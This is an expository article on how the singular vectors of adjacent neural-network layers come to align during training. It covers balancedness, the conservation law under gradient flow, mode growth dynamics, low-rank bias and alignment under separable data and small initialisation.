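# Alignment of singular vectors between adjacent layers during neural network training

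## What it means for two adjacent layers to be aligned

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that training adjusts to improve the network's outputs. The singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction, and a factor by which the layer amplifies whatever lies along the input direction. Two adjacent layers are aligned when the first layer's strongest output directions coincide with the second layer's strongest input directions. Network design doesn't require alignment, but training provably produces it in certain simplified networks. The evidence is patchier for networks used in practice.

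### One layer

Write the input as a column of numbers x and the weight matrix as W, so that the layer computes Wx. (Real layers usually add a constant offset and then apply some nonlinear function; both can wait.) The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes W as a sum of terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so v₁ᵀx is a single number, the amount of v₁ in the input x. The layer multiplies that amount by σ₁ and outputs the result along u₁. In general, the input direction vₖ is called a right singular vector, its gain σₖ a singular value, and the matching output direction uₖ a left singular vector. By convention, the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

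The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) turns the input (0.6, 0.8) into (10, 0) and the input (0.8, −0.6) into (0, 5). The two inputs have length one and are at right angles. The outputs are also at right angles, and scaling them to length one gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The full singular value decomposition is therefore a gain of 10 from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) and a gain of 5 from (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1). Any other input is a mixture of these two inputs.

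### Two layers in a row

Now let a second layer follow, with matrix W′, gains σ′ⱼ, input directions v′ⱼ and output directions u′ⱼ. If nothing nonlinear happens in between, the pair computes W′Wx. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pairing of an output direction k of the first layer with an input direction j of the second:

W′W = Σⱼ Σₖ σ′ⱼ σₖ (v′ⱼ·uₖ) u′ⱼvₖᵀ

Since v′ⱼ and uₖ are unit vectors, v′ⱼ·uₖ is the cosine of the angle between them. Each term is therefore scaled by the product of the two gains and this cosine, and it is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, even if both gains are large.

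The example shows how much this matters when only the second layer's input directions are rotated. The first layer stays as it was, with its strongest output along (1, 0), and the second layer has gains of 2 and 1.

| Second layer's strongest input direction | Cosine with (1, 0) | Gains of the two layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 20 and 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 16.6 and 6.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 10 and 10 |

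Suppose each of two layers amplifies its strong direction twice as much as its weak one. If the first layer's strong output direction matches the second layer's strong input direction, the two layers together amplify one direction four times as much as the other. If it matches the second layer's weak input direction instead, they amplify both directions equally, even though each layer's singular values are the same in both cases.

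If every output direction coincides with the input direction of the same rank, all the mixed terms drop out and one chain per direction is left:

W′W = Σₖ σ′ₖσₖ u′ₖvₖᵀ

The same cancellation works at any depth. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) write an aligned network as the product of the last layer's output directions, a diagonal matrix of gains for each layer, and the first layer's input directions, because all the directions in between cancel. Without alignment, this simplification isn't available. Wendin and Altafini (2025) stress in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the SVD extends badly to products of matrices. In the middle row of the table, for example, neither 16.6 nor 6.0 is the product of one gain from each layer.

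### Measuring alignment

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, compare adjacent layers using an alignment matrix of absolute cosines |uₖ·v′ⱼ|, with one row for each output direction uₖ of a layer and one column for each input direction v′ⱼ of the next. If the layers are perfectly aligned, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Layer alignment is a narrower term for whether the top output directions agree with the top input directions, and researchers often reduce it to the single entry |u₁·v′₁|.

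Wendin and Altafini point out that the squared cosines in each row and each column add up to one, counting directions with zero gain. An output direction that fully matches one input direction is therefore orthogonal to all the others, and one that matches none of them well must overlap slightly with many. So a nonzero entry is not evidence of alignment by itself. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, gives a typical value of about 0.05 for two unrelated directions with 256 components.

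The absolute value is needed because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves their term in the sum unchanged, so software may return either pair.

The order of the gains matters more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues define alignment with an "unsorted, signed" decomposition, in which the gains may come in any order. Their definition tests whether channels stay separate, so the bottom row of the table above counts as aligned, since each output direction still meets exactly one input direction. The row's layer alignment is zero, however, because that measure tests whether strong channels feed strong ones.

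Equal gains also cause problems, because the decomposition then fixes only the plane that the two directions span, and any perpendicular pair in that plane will do. Nearly equal gains have nearly the same effect. Wendin and Altafini simulated a five-layer network without nonlinearities on data whose singular values came in close pairs. The layers moved towards alignment as the network learned the first of each pair and away from it as the network learned the second, although each pair as a whole stayed roughly perpendicular to the rest. Individual directions can therefore score poorly even when the planes agree well.

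Which singular vectors to compare depends on how an author writes the layer. With the layer as Wx, alignment compares its left singular vectors with the next layer's right ones. With inputs as rows and the layer as xW, alignment compares its right singular vectors with the next layer's left ones. The geometry is the same, but anyone who copies a formula from one convention to the other without swapping left and right will measure something else.

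### Linear networks and balanced layers

Most theorems about alignment concern deep linear networks, which multiply their layers' weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) acknowledge that these networks will perform poorly on complex real problems.

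Depth changes how a linear network trains. Suppose a single weight w has to reach a target s, with half the squared error as the penalty. Following the gradient, it moves at the rate s − w. Now replace it with two weights in sequence, a and b, whose product has to reach s. Then a moves at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab), so each weight's progress depends on the other. With a target of 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, each begins about a hundred times more slowly than the single weight would, then speeds up as the other grows. In full-sized linear networks, Saxe and colleagues found the long plateaus and sudden drops in error that also occur in nonlinear networks, which is why theorists study the linear ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of networks with nonlinear units, also treats deep linear networks as a tractable way to isolate the influence of depth on learning.

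A second simplification is gradient flow. Gradient descent changes the weights in finite steps against the slope of the error, and gradient flow is its limit as the step size shrinks to zero. The weights then follow a smooth curve described by a differential equation. Nobody trains networks this way, but it makes proofs much simpler.

The task alone does not determine whether layers align. Given enough data, a single matrix has one best setting, but a deep linear network has infinitely many, as Wendin and Altafini show, because one can multiply a layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer. This can change the angles between the two layers' singular vectors without changing the network's function. If trained layers are aligned, the cause must be the initial weights and how training changed them.

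One possible reason for layers to align is that alignment keeps the weights small. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, among pairs of layers with a given product, an aligned pair with equal gains in both layers has the smallest sum of squared weights. The pair in the top row of the table has a sum of 130. Two aligned layers that each have gains of √20 and √5 have a sum of 50, and their product has the same gains as the first pair's product. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) write in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that aligned layers do not "waste norm" on components that the multiplication would eliminate.

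Alignment with equal gains is what theorists call balancedness. The imbalance matrix of two adjacent layers is

W′ᵀW′ − WWᵀ

and a network is balanced when this matrix is zero for every adjacent pair. To see what that requires, put in the decompositions. W′ᵀW′ contains only the second layer's input directions and squared gains, and WWᵀ only the first layer's output directions and squared gains. If the two are equal, the nonzero gains must match and one can choose the directions to match as well. So balancedness implies alignment. The reverse fails: the top row of the table is perfectly aligned, yet its imbalance matrix has −96 and −24 on the diagonal. The distinction matters because gradient flow in a deep linear network leaves the imbalance matrix unchanged, whereas it can destroy an alignment that lacks balance.

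The order of the transposes also needs care here. Radhakrishnan and colleagues number their layers from the input, but when they summarise earlier work they write the condition as WᵀW = W′W′ᵀ, which fits layers numbered from the output.

Saxe and colleagues started from a different condition that does not require equal gains. All adjacent layers were aligned at the start, and the outermost directions also matched those of the training data. In such a network, which Wendin and Altafini call decoupled, each chain of aligned directions learns its own part of the task independently of the others.

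### Three comparisons under one name

Outside linear networks, "alignment" refers to three measurements that can give different results. The one described so far compares adjacent weight matrices and doesn't account for the nonlinearity between them. For example, suppose the two layers in the top row of the table have a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, but it maps (−0.6, −0.8) to (−10, 0), which the ReLU sets to zero, so the second layer receives nothing, even though the cosine is 1 in both cases.

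To account for this, researchers use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a function's output with respect to its input, which gives the best linear description of the function near a particular input. For a ReLU network without offsets, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, write the Jacobian as the product of the weight matrices with diagonal gates in between. Each gate's diagonal has a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. The cosine in the product expansion is then replaced by v′ⱼ·Duₖ, where D is the gate, and this value varies with the input.

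Many modern networks consist of blocks that each contain several weight matrices, with a skip connection that adds each block's input to its output. Studies of alignment in these networks usually compare block Jacobians. A block's Jacobian is the derivative, with respect to the block's input, of what the block adds. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) computes these Jacobians for image classifiers. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) computes them for language models, where every pair of positions in the text has its own Jacobian. Agreement between block Jacobians is only weak evidence about whether any two weight matrices inside the blocks align.

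Skip connections also let us compare two blocks' input directions with each other, and likewise their output directions, because all the blocks add to the same running list of numbers. Both groups mainly measure this same-side coupling. They take the top output directions U′ and input directions V′ of one block and compute U′ᵀJV′ from another block's Jacobian J. The result is close to diagonal when the two blocks share both input and output directions.

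Two blocks can agree in this way even if the second does not respond to what the first adds. Suppose both have the Jacobian uvᵀ, with u orthogonal to v. Their coupling is perfect, but whatever the first block adds lies along u, and the second does not respond to that direction. Li and Papyan therefore also examine the swapped matrix V′ᵀJU′, which compares output directions with input directions. They find that it is diagonal too, so the input and output directions coincide in their networks.

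Two adjacent layers can have similar input directions without the first layer's output aligning with the second's input. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, measured both relations between the weight matrices of 16-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. With skip connections and tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, alignment between the top input directions of neighbouring layers averaged 0.85, while output-to-input alignment was 0.15. Without skip connections and with ReLU, the figures were 0.36 and 0.59. Rotating the space between two linear layers turns the first layer's top output direction, u₁, and the second's top input direction, v′₁, together, so it doesn't change the cosine between them. A same-side comparison, such as input to input, requires both layers to use a common set of axes.

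### Two open questions

The degree of alignment that training produces varies between networks and optimisers. Linear theory often assumes balanced or very small starting weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that larger practical networks do not start balanced, and that a slight alignment of the top directions appears early in training and then blurs. Lee trained small ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 and found |u₁·v′₁| close to 1 late in training with one optimiser, but only partial alignment with another.

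If two strong directions in adjacent layers have a cosine near 1, a signal along the first would pass strongly through the second, at least if the nonlinearity let it through. We can't tell from the weights of the two layers whether real inputs ever carry that signal, or whether anything later in the network depends on it. Finding out requires removing the signal and checking whether the network's outputs change.

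## Why gradient flow keeps linear layers balanced

Under gradient flow, the imbalance matrix W′ᵀW′ − WWᵀ of two adjacent layers in a deep linear network stays constant. A network that starts balanced therefore stays balanced, and its layers stay aligned throughout training, whatever the task. The proof uses little more than the chain rule. It also leads to an equation for how fast each direction of the network grows, which explains why a network with small initial weights learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones.

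### The conservation law

Take two adjacent layers W and W′ anywhere in the network. Write B for the product of all the layers before them and A for the product of all the layers after them. The whole network then computes the single matrix

M = A W′ W B

and the loss depends on the weights only through M. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M, a matrix with one derivative for each entry of M. A small change dW in the layer W changes M by A W′ dW B, and a small change dW′ changes it by A dW′ W B. The chain rule turns these into the gradients of the two layers:

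gradient for W = W′ᵀ (AᵀGBᵀ)

gradient for W′ = (AᵀGBᵀ) Wᵀ

The bracket is the same in both lines, because it is the gradient with respect to the product W′W. Now multiply the gradient for W′ by W′ᵀ on the left, and the gradient for W by Wᵀ on the right. Both products equal W′ᵀ(AᵀGBᵀ)Wᵀ. Under gradient flow each layer moves at minus its gradient, so the velocities obey the same equality:

W′ᵀ (dW′/dt) = (dW/dt) Wᵀ

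If we add this equation to its own transpose, then by the product rule the left side becomes the rate of change of W′ᵀW′ and the right side that of WWᵀ. The two matrices always change at the same rate, so their difference is constant.

The deeper reason is the symmetry noted earlier. Multiplying W by an invertible matrix can be undone in W′, so the loss is flat along a family of directions in weight space. The gradient has no component along those directions, which is equivalent to the equality between the two products. Saxe and colleagues derived the simplest case in 2013 using Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. For a chain with one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second, a² − b² stays constant.

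Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, proved the matrix version for networks of any depth, assuming every layer is linear. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that it is enough for the two layers in question to have no nonlinearity between them, so the rest of the network can be nonlinear. The derivation above makes this plausible, since it uses only the fact that the loss depends on W and W′ through their product. With a ReLU between the two layers, a weaker law about the sizes of the weights still holds. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) states the result for every loss with continuous second derivatives.

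The law holds just as exactly for networks that start unbalanced. In the earlier example of an aligned but unbalanced pair, the squared weights sum to 125 in the first layer and 5 in the second. Gradient flow would preserve that gap of 120 throughout training on any task.

### From zero imbalance to matching directions

When the imbalance is zero, W′ᵀW′ and WWᵀ are the same matrix. We can use its eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches, as both the output directions of W and the input directions of W′. The stretching factors are the squared gains, so adjacent layers have the same nonzero gains.

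Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, extend this to the whole network one layer at a time. They start from any singular value decomposition of the first layer and use its output directions as the input directions of the second. The second layer's output directions then become the third's input directions, and so on up to the last layer. All the matrices in between cancel from the product, leaving

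M = U Sᴸ Vᵀ

where L is the number of layers, V holds the first layer's input directions, U the last layer's output directions, and S the gains that all the layers share. Each layer's gain is thus the L-th root of the network's gain. If a balanced four-layer network amplifies some direction by 16, every layer amplifies it by 2. The layers also have the same rank, meaning the same number of nonzero gains, so the narrowest layer limits the rank of all the others. Layers of different widths differ only in how many zero gains they have.

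When several gains are equal, balancedness fixes only the space that their directions span. Arora and colleagues therefore include an arbitrary rotation or reflection within each group of equal gains. This doesn't affect their result, because the rotation or reflection commutes with a matrix that stretches the whole group equally.

A perfectly balanced network can still appear unaligned when its singular vectors are measured. Suppose each layer is an independent random square orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. All gains are 1, so W′ᵀW′ and WWᵀ both equal the identity matrix and the network is balanced, but the computed singular vectors of adjacent layers would have cosines at chance level. Once training separates the gains, the individual directions become well defined, and balancedness forces them to match. Directions with zero gain never become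 well defined, however long training lasts.

Balancedness aligns adjacent layers with each other, but not necessarily with the data. Their shared directions can rotate during training as long as adjacent layers rotate together. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) derives how the outermost directions, the singular vectors of M, change. In a balanced network with distinct, nonzero gains, they stop changing only when they are also singular vectors of the gradient G. In the paper's experiments with two-layer networks starting near zero, the singular vectors of M stayed close to those of G for as long as the weights were changing.

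### How fast one mode grows

A mode is one term in the singular value decomposition of M, with strength s, input direction v and output direction u. Its growth rate follows from adding up what each layer contributes. For layer j, let Aⱼ be the product of the later layers and Bⱼ the product of the earlier ones. The product rule and the gradients above give

dM/dt = −Σⱼ AⱼAⱼᵀ G BⱼᵀBⱼ

In a balanced network every layer amplifies the mode by the same gain, σ = s^(1/L). There are L − j layers after layer j, so AⱼAⱼᵀ multiplies u by σ^(2(L−j)). There are j − 1 layers before it, so BⱼᵀBⱼ multiplies v by σ^(2(j−1)). The exponents always add up to 2(L − 1), whichever layer we pick. All L layers therefore contribute equally to the growth of s, and since σ^(2(L−1)) equals s^(2−2/L), the total is

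ds/dt = L · s^(2−2/L) · (−uᵀGv)

The rotation of u and v adds nothing, because a unit vector can only move at right angles to itself. The last factor is the rate at which the loss would fall if s increased.

Arora and colleagues proved this equation in their 2019 paper on matrix factorization, building on the previous year's equation for dM/dt. Saxe and colleagues had already derived it for squared error and decoupled starting weights. Their exponent looks different because they count layers of neurons instead of weight matrices. Haas and colleagues have since extended the equation to linear networks with fixed on-off gates between the layers, if the gated layers start balanced.

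Depth enters the equation only through the factor L · s^(2−2/L). With one layer the factor is 1, and the mode follows the pull. With two layers it is 2s, and at great depth it approaches L · s². Small modes therefore grow slowly and speed up as they get larger. The layer widths don't appear in the equation.

A mode that starts at exactly zero never grows, and no mode can pass through zero and change sign. This can make a balanced network fail. For example, two layers might have one weight each, both starting at 0.1, with a target product of −1. The weights stay equal, so their product can't become negative, and both shrink towards zero. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) proves that such failures exist for networks of any even depth, whatever the learning rate.

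### Strong directions first

To see the equation at work, take a two-layer network with half the squared error as its loss and whitened inputs, meaning that the input components are uncorrelated and have the same unit scale. Up to a constant, the loss is then half the squared distance between M and a target matrix, which holds the correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs. Suppose that the target has singular values 4 and 1, and that M starts with the same singular vectors as the target. A mode with target c then feels a pull of c − s, and it grows at the rate

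ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. Starting from s₀, the mode reaches half its target at

t = (1/2c) · ln((c − s₀)/s₀)

If both modes start at 0.01, the strong one reaches half its final value at time ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75 and the weak one at ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. At time 1.32, the strong mode has completed 99% of its growth, while the weak mode is still at 0.12. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

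In a single matrix, by contrast, each mode grows at the rate c − s, so both would be half learned at about the same time, 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other depths, with both modes of M starting at 0.01 in each case.

| Layers | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Weak mode's strength when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
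| 2 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 3.77 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 4.68 | 0.017 |

The order in which the modes are learned depends on their starting at the same value. In the two-layer network, a weak mode that began above about 0.18 would be learned before a strong mode that began at 0.01. Wendin and Altafini describe a different regime, in which networks that start far from zero learn faster and learn all the singular values at the same time.

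The example also assumes that M has the right directions from the beginning, which is not true of a random start. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two-layer networks from small random weights on 32 items with a tree-like structure. The learning curves were close to the formula's predictions but somewhat delayed, because modes compete with each other until they separate. A network with tanh units followed similar curves, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

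More recent work applies the same mathematics to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the training of linear diffusion models whose layers start aligned with each other and with the data. The time to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. Depth only partly explains this order, because the inputs are not whitened and even a single layer learns high-variance directions first. The order persisted in nonlinear networks with fully connected layers, but convolutional networks learned many patterns almost simultaneously.

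Depth's effect on overall learning speed is less clear. The factor L · s^(2−2/L) is below 1 when a mode is small and above 1 when it is large, so depth slows a mode's growth at first and speeds it up later. Saxe and colleagues concluded that depth slows training modestly with squared error. Arora, Cohen and Hazan found that depth can speed up training when the loss raises errors to a power greater than two.

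### Why depth favours low rank

In the two-mode example, the preference for strong directions is temporary because both modes eventually reach their targets. A network that trains long enough ends up with the same M at any depth. The preference has lasting effects when the data do not determine M uniquely, because training can then stop before the weak modes have grown.

Arora and colleagues illustrate this in the 2019 paper with a task that supplies only one number, a weighted sum of the entries of M. They assume that the directions of M have settled, so the pulls on any two modes keep a fixed ratio. Suppose the ratio is 4 to 1 and both modes start at 0.01. With one layer, the weak mode grows a quarter as fast as the strong one. With two layers, it grows only as the fourth root of the strong mode. With three or more, it stays below a fixed limit however large the strong mode becomes. That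 limit is 0.024 at depth three and 0.018 at depth four. Training ends once the strong mode alone fits the measurement, which leaves M close to a matrix of rank one.

They also tested the idea on matrix completion, where a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and predicts the rest. The matrices were random, 100 by 100, with a true rank of 5 or 10. None of the layers was narrow enough to force a low rank. When few entries were given, networks with three or four layers recovered the missing ones much more accurately than networks with two. Networks of all depths did well when many entries were given.

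Matrix completion experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that gradient descent does not simply minimise the nuclear norm, the main candidate for a familiar measure of size that it might be minimising. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values and a common stand-in for rank. With few visible entries, the networks ended with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum and a lower effective rank, a count of the directions that matter based on the entropy of the normalised singular values. The effect was stronger for three layers than for two. Smaller starting weights lowered the rank further at depth two but made no visible difference at depth three. Arora and colleagues also prove that, in a special case where the measurement matrices commute, networks of any depth do reach the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the starting weights shrink to zero.

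It seems that the path of training matters here and that no single norm summarises it. Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved a related theorem that supports this view. Under mild conditions, no penalty added to the loss of a single matrix can reproduce the effect of extra linear layers.

### Why small starting weights are nearly balanced

Exact balance is a special condition, and independent random layers don't satisfy it. Arora and colleagues therefore work with a tolerance in their convergence analysis. They call a network δ-balanced if the imbalance matrix of every adjacent pair has a Frobenius norm of at most δ, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For normally distributed starting weights with standard deviation ε, they show that this holds with probability at least

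1 − 10 L ε⁴ d³/δ²

where d is the largest layer width. The fourth power makes small weights very effective. Halving ε cuts the bound on the probability of failure by a factor of sixteen.

Small random layers don't start out aligned. Two independent 100 by 100 layers with ε = 0.001 typically have an imbalance of about 0.0014, which is about the same as the norm of WWᵀ. Relative to their size, the layers are as unbalanced as any two unrelated matrices, since shrinking a matrix doesn't rotate its singular vectors.

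Cohen and Razin explain that the imbalance stays fixed while the weights grow, so it matters less and less relative to them. For example, suppose two single weights start at 0.02 and 0.01 and their product has to reach 1. The difference of their squares stays at 0.0003, so although one weight is twice the other at the start, they differ by less than 0.02% by the end.

The same happens with matrices, one direction at a time. Suppose training raises the two leading gains of the small random layers to about 2 and 1. Their squares are 4 and 1, and the imbalance is still 0.0014. By a standard result on perturbed matrices, the angle between matching directions is at most on the order of the imbalance divided by the gap between the squared gains, here less than a thousandth of a radian. This bound does not guarantee alignment for directions that training has left near their starting size.

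Common starting weights are much larger than this. A typical scheme for layers of width 100 uses a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an imbalance of about 14, while the largest squared gain is only about 4. When Du and colleagues describe such schemes as starting with small differences between layers, they mean differences in total squared weight. Each layer's total is about 100 here, and two layers typically differ by about 2, so the totals can be nearly equal even when the layers' singular vectors are unrelated.

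Starting with smaller weights slows learning, and the mode equation lets us calculate by how much. If every layer's gain on a mode starts at 0.001 and the target is 1, a two-layer network has learned half the mode by about time 7. A three-layer network needs about 1,000, and a four-layer network about 500,000. Arora, Golowich and colleagues also note that small weights make balance likely, but very small ones make fast convergence unlikely. For a three-layer network with one output, a target of norm 1 and a start halfway to it, their convergence theorem allows an initial imbalance of only about 0.00004. The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, which keeps the imbalance to at most twice the permitted starting value if the learning rate is small enough.

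A network starts exactly balanced if every layer is set to the identity matrix, or if a random matrix M is decomposed and each of the L layers is given the L-th root of its singular values. Any matrix M can be split this way, so balance doesn't restrict what the network can represent. But few networks start balanced, and Haas and colleagues object that the assumption excludes standard random initialisation. Ji and Telgarsky prove that, for a class of classification problems, alignment can also arise without a balanced start.

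## How alignment emerges when layers start unaligned

Gradient flow never removes the imbalance between two adjacent linear layers, but the layers can still align if their weights become large compared with that imbalance. One way is for the weights to grow without limit, which happens under certain losses when a flat boundary can separate the two classes in the training data. Another is to start with tiny weights, which makes the imbalance tiny too. The layers can then align before the loss has visibly changed. Neither argument covers a network whose weights start at an ordinary size and stop growing once the network fits its target.

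### Separable data and growing weights

Ji and Telgarsky study linear networks for binary classification, where each example x has a label y of +1 or −1. The network may have any number of layers but only one output, so its last weight matrix is a single row. The sign of the output is the predicted class. The data must be linearly separable, which here means that some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes.

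The loss on an example depends on z, the label times the output, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss must strictly decrease as z rises, approach zero for large z, and grow without limit as z becomes very negative. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) and the exponential loss e^(−z) meet these conditions, but squared error doesn't. A loss that meets them never reaches zero, and larger outputs still reduce it even when every prediction is right.

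Ji and Telgarsky also assume that the initial risk (the average loss over the training examples) is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero, and that the initial gradient is not zero. Setting the first layer to zero and the others to random values satisfies both conditions, provided the product of the others isn't zero.

Without this condition, training can stall at zero. This can happen in a balanced network whose product has the wrong sign. For example, if two layers each have a single weight, 0.5 and −0.5, both weights shrink towards zero when reducing the exponential loss requires a positive product.

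Under these assumptions, gradient flow has four consequences:

- The risk tends to zero.
- The norm of every layer tends to infinity.
- Each layer, divided by its norm, tends to a matrix of rank one, built from its top output direction and its top input direction.
- For every pair of adjacent layers, |u₁·v′₁| tends to 1.

### Why growth leads to alignment

The proof begins by showing that the weights can't stay bounded. The norm of the first layer's gradient equals the norm of the product of the later layers times the norm of the whole network's gradient. If the weights stayed bounded, separability would keep the second norm above some positive number. If the product of the later layers approached zero, the network's output would too, and the risk would return to its value for a zero output. That can't happen, because gradient flow never raises the risk and the starting condition ensures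 that it soon drops below that value. So the first layer's gradient would stay above a fixed size and the risk would keep falling at no less than a fixed rate, which is impossible because the risk can't be negative.

At least one layer must therefore grow without limit. By the conservation law, the difference between any two layers' total squared weights is constant, so all the others grow with it.

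Each layer approaches rank one because the network has a single output. The last layer is a row, so it has only one nonzero gain. Ji and Telgarsky work backwards from it with the conservation law to show that in every layer the squares of all the gains except the largest add up to at most a constant D. D depends only on the initial weights and is zero if the network starts balanced. The largest gain goes to infinity while the others stay bounded.

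To see why the top directions then match, feed the first layer's top output direction u₁ into the next layer. Write σ₁(0) and σ′₁(0) for the two layers' initial top gains. Since the imbalance is constant, the squared length of W′u₁ is at least σ₁² − σ₁(0)². The next layer can amplify u₁ this much only along its own top input direction v′₁, because its other squared gains add up to at most D. This gives

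σ₁² − σ₁(0)² ≤ |W′u₁|² ≤ (u₁·v′₁)² σ′₁² + D

The conservation law also implies that σ₁² is at least σ′₁² − σ′₁(0)². Combining the two gives the bound

(u₁·v′₁)² ≥ 1 − C/σ′₁², where C = D + σ₁(0)² + σ′₁(0)²

### How large the weights must become

If C is 1.5 and the next layer's top gain is 1, the lower bound on the squared cosine is −0.5, which every squared cosine satisfies. At a gain of 2 the bound is 0.625, so the cosine is at least 0.79. At a gain of 5 the bound is 0.94, so the cosine is at least 0.97.

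Common starting weights make C much larger. In a three-layer network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, drawing all the weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes C roughly 115 for the first two layers. Most of this comes from D, because the first two layers start with a total squared weight of about 100 each and the last with about 1. The bound is uninformative until the second layer's top gain approaches 11. If the other layers have similar top gains, the whole network amplifies its main direction more than a thousandfold. For inputs of length at most one, with every example at least 0.1 from the best boundary, the exponential loss would by then be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which no practical training run reaches.

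The bound is loose, so real layers may align much sooner. For example, C includes the initial squared gains even for a balanced network, which is exactly aligned from the start. Ji and Telgarsky prove only what happens in the limit and give no rate. In their simulation of a four-layer network on synthetic data, the top gain accounted for nearly all of each layer's norm as the risk fell. They also trained a three-layer network to separate two circles of points. Each layer flattened the points further towards a line, and that line matched the top input direction of the next layer.

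### The classifier that results, and finite steps

Once the layers are aligned and close to rank one, the network's prediction depends on the input only through the first layer's top input direction. For the logistic and exponential losses, Ji and Telgarsky prove that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The result holds for almost all data sets in which those nearest examples span the input space. Gradient descent on a single layer finds the same boundary, so adding layers does not change the eventual classifier in this setting.

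The proof uses alignment to limit the part of the first layer perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction. If this part becomes too large, alignment makes the corresponding part of the whole network large as well, and the gradient then stops the perpendicular part from growing. The layer's norm keeps increasing, so the perpendicular part becomes negligible by comparison. Earlier work on deep linear networks assumed that the risk tends to zero and that the gradient settles into a fixed direction, but Ji and Telgarsky need neither assumption.

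Ordinary gradient descent breaks the conservation law slightly. At each step, the changes proportional to the step size cancel, but those proportional to its square do not. Ji and Telgarsky limit this error by shrinking the steps as the weights grow and by assuming a loss with bounded slope and curvature, which includes the logistic loss but not the exponential. For a three-layer network with logistic loss, their formula allows a step of about 0.003 when the layers' norms are at most 2, but only about 0.000004 when they are at most 10. Under these conditions, the squared-step terms add up to at most twice the initial risk over all of training, which is negligible compared with weights that grow without limit. The proof doesn't cover a constant step size.

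### Alignment before the loss moves

With squared error, a network's weights stop growing once it fits the target, so the imbalance has to be small from the beginning for the layers to align. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) describe silent alignment, in which a network with very small initial weights finds the relevant directions while its loss is still almost at its initial value.

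Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one output, trained by gradient flow on whitened inputs. The target output is s times the amount of some unit vector β in the input. Let W be the first layer and write the second layer's weights as a column a, so that the network computes aᵀWx. While the weights are tiny, the output is negligible compared with the target, and the layers follow

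da/dt = s·Wβ and dW/dt = s·aβᵀ

Let p = Wβ, the first layer's output when the input is β. The second equation gives dp/dt = s·a, so a and p each grow in the direction of the other. Their sum grows as e^(st) and their difference shrinks as e^(−st), so they converge on the same vector. The rest of W stays near its starting size. Within a few multiples of 1/s, W is therefore close to aβᵀ, so its top output direction matches the second layer's input direction and its top input direction matches β.

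For example, if s = 1 and a and p start at right angles, each with length 0.0001, then the cosine between them is tanh(2t) while the weights are small.

| Time | Cosine between a and Wβ | Strength learned (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.00000004 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.0000003 |
| 9.6 | 1.000 | 0.5 |

Initial weights ten times smaller would leave the early cosines unchanged and delay the half-learned point by 2.3 units of time. In general, alignment takes time of order 1/s regardless of the initial weight scale σ, while the loss starts to fall after time of order (1/s)·ln(s/σ²). This gap widens only logarithmically as σ shrinks, so the initial weights must be very small for alignment to finish clearly before the loss starts to fall.

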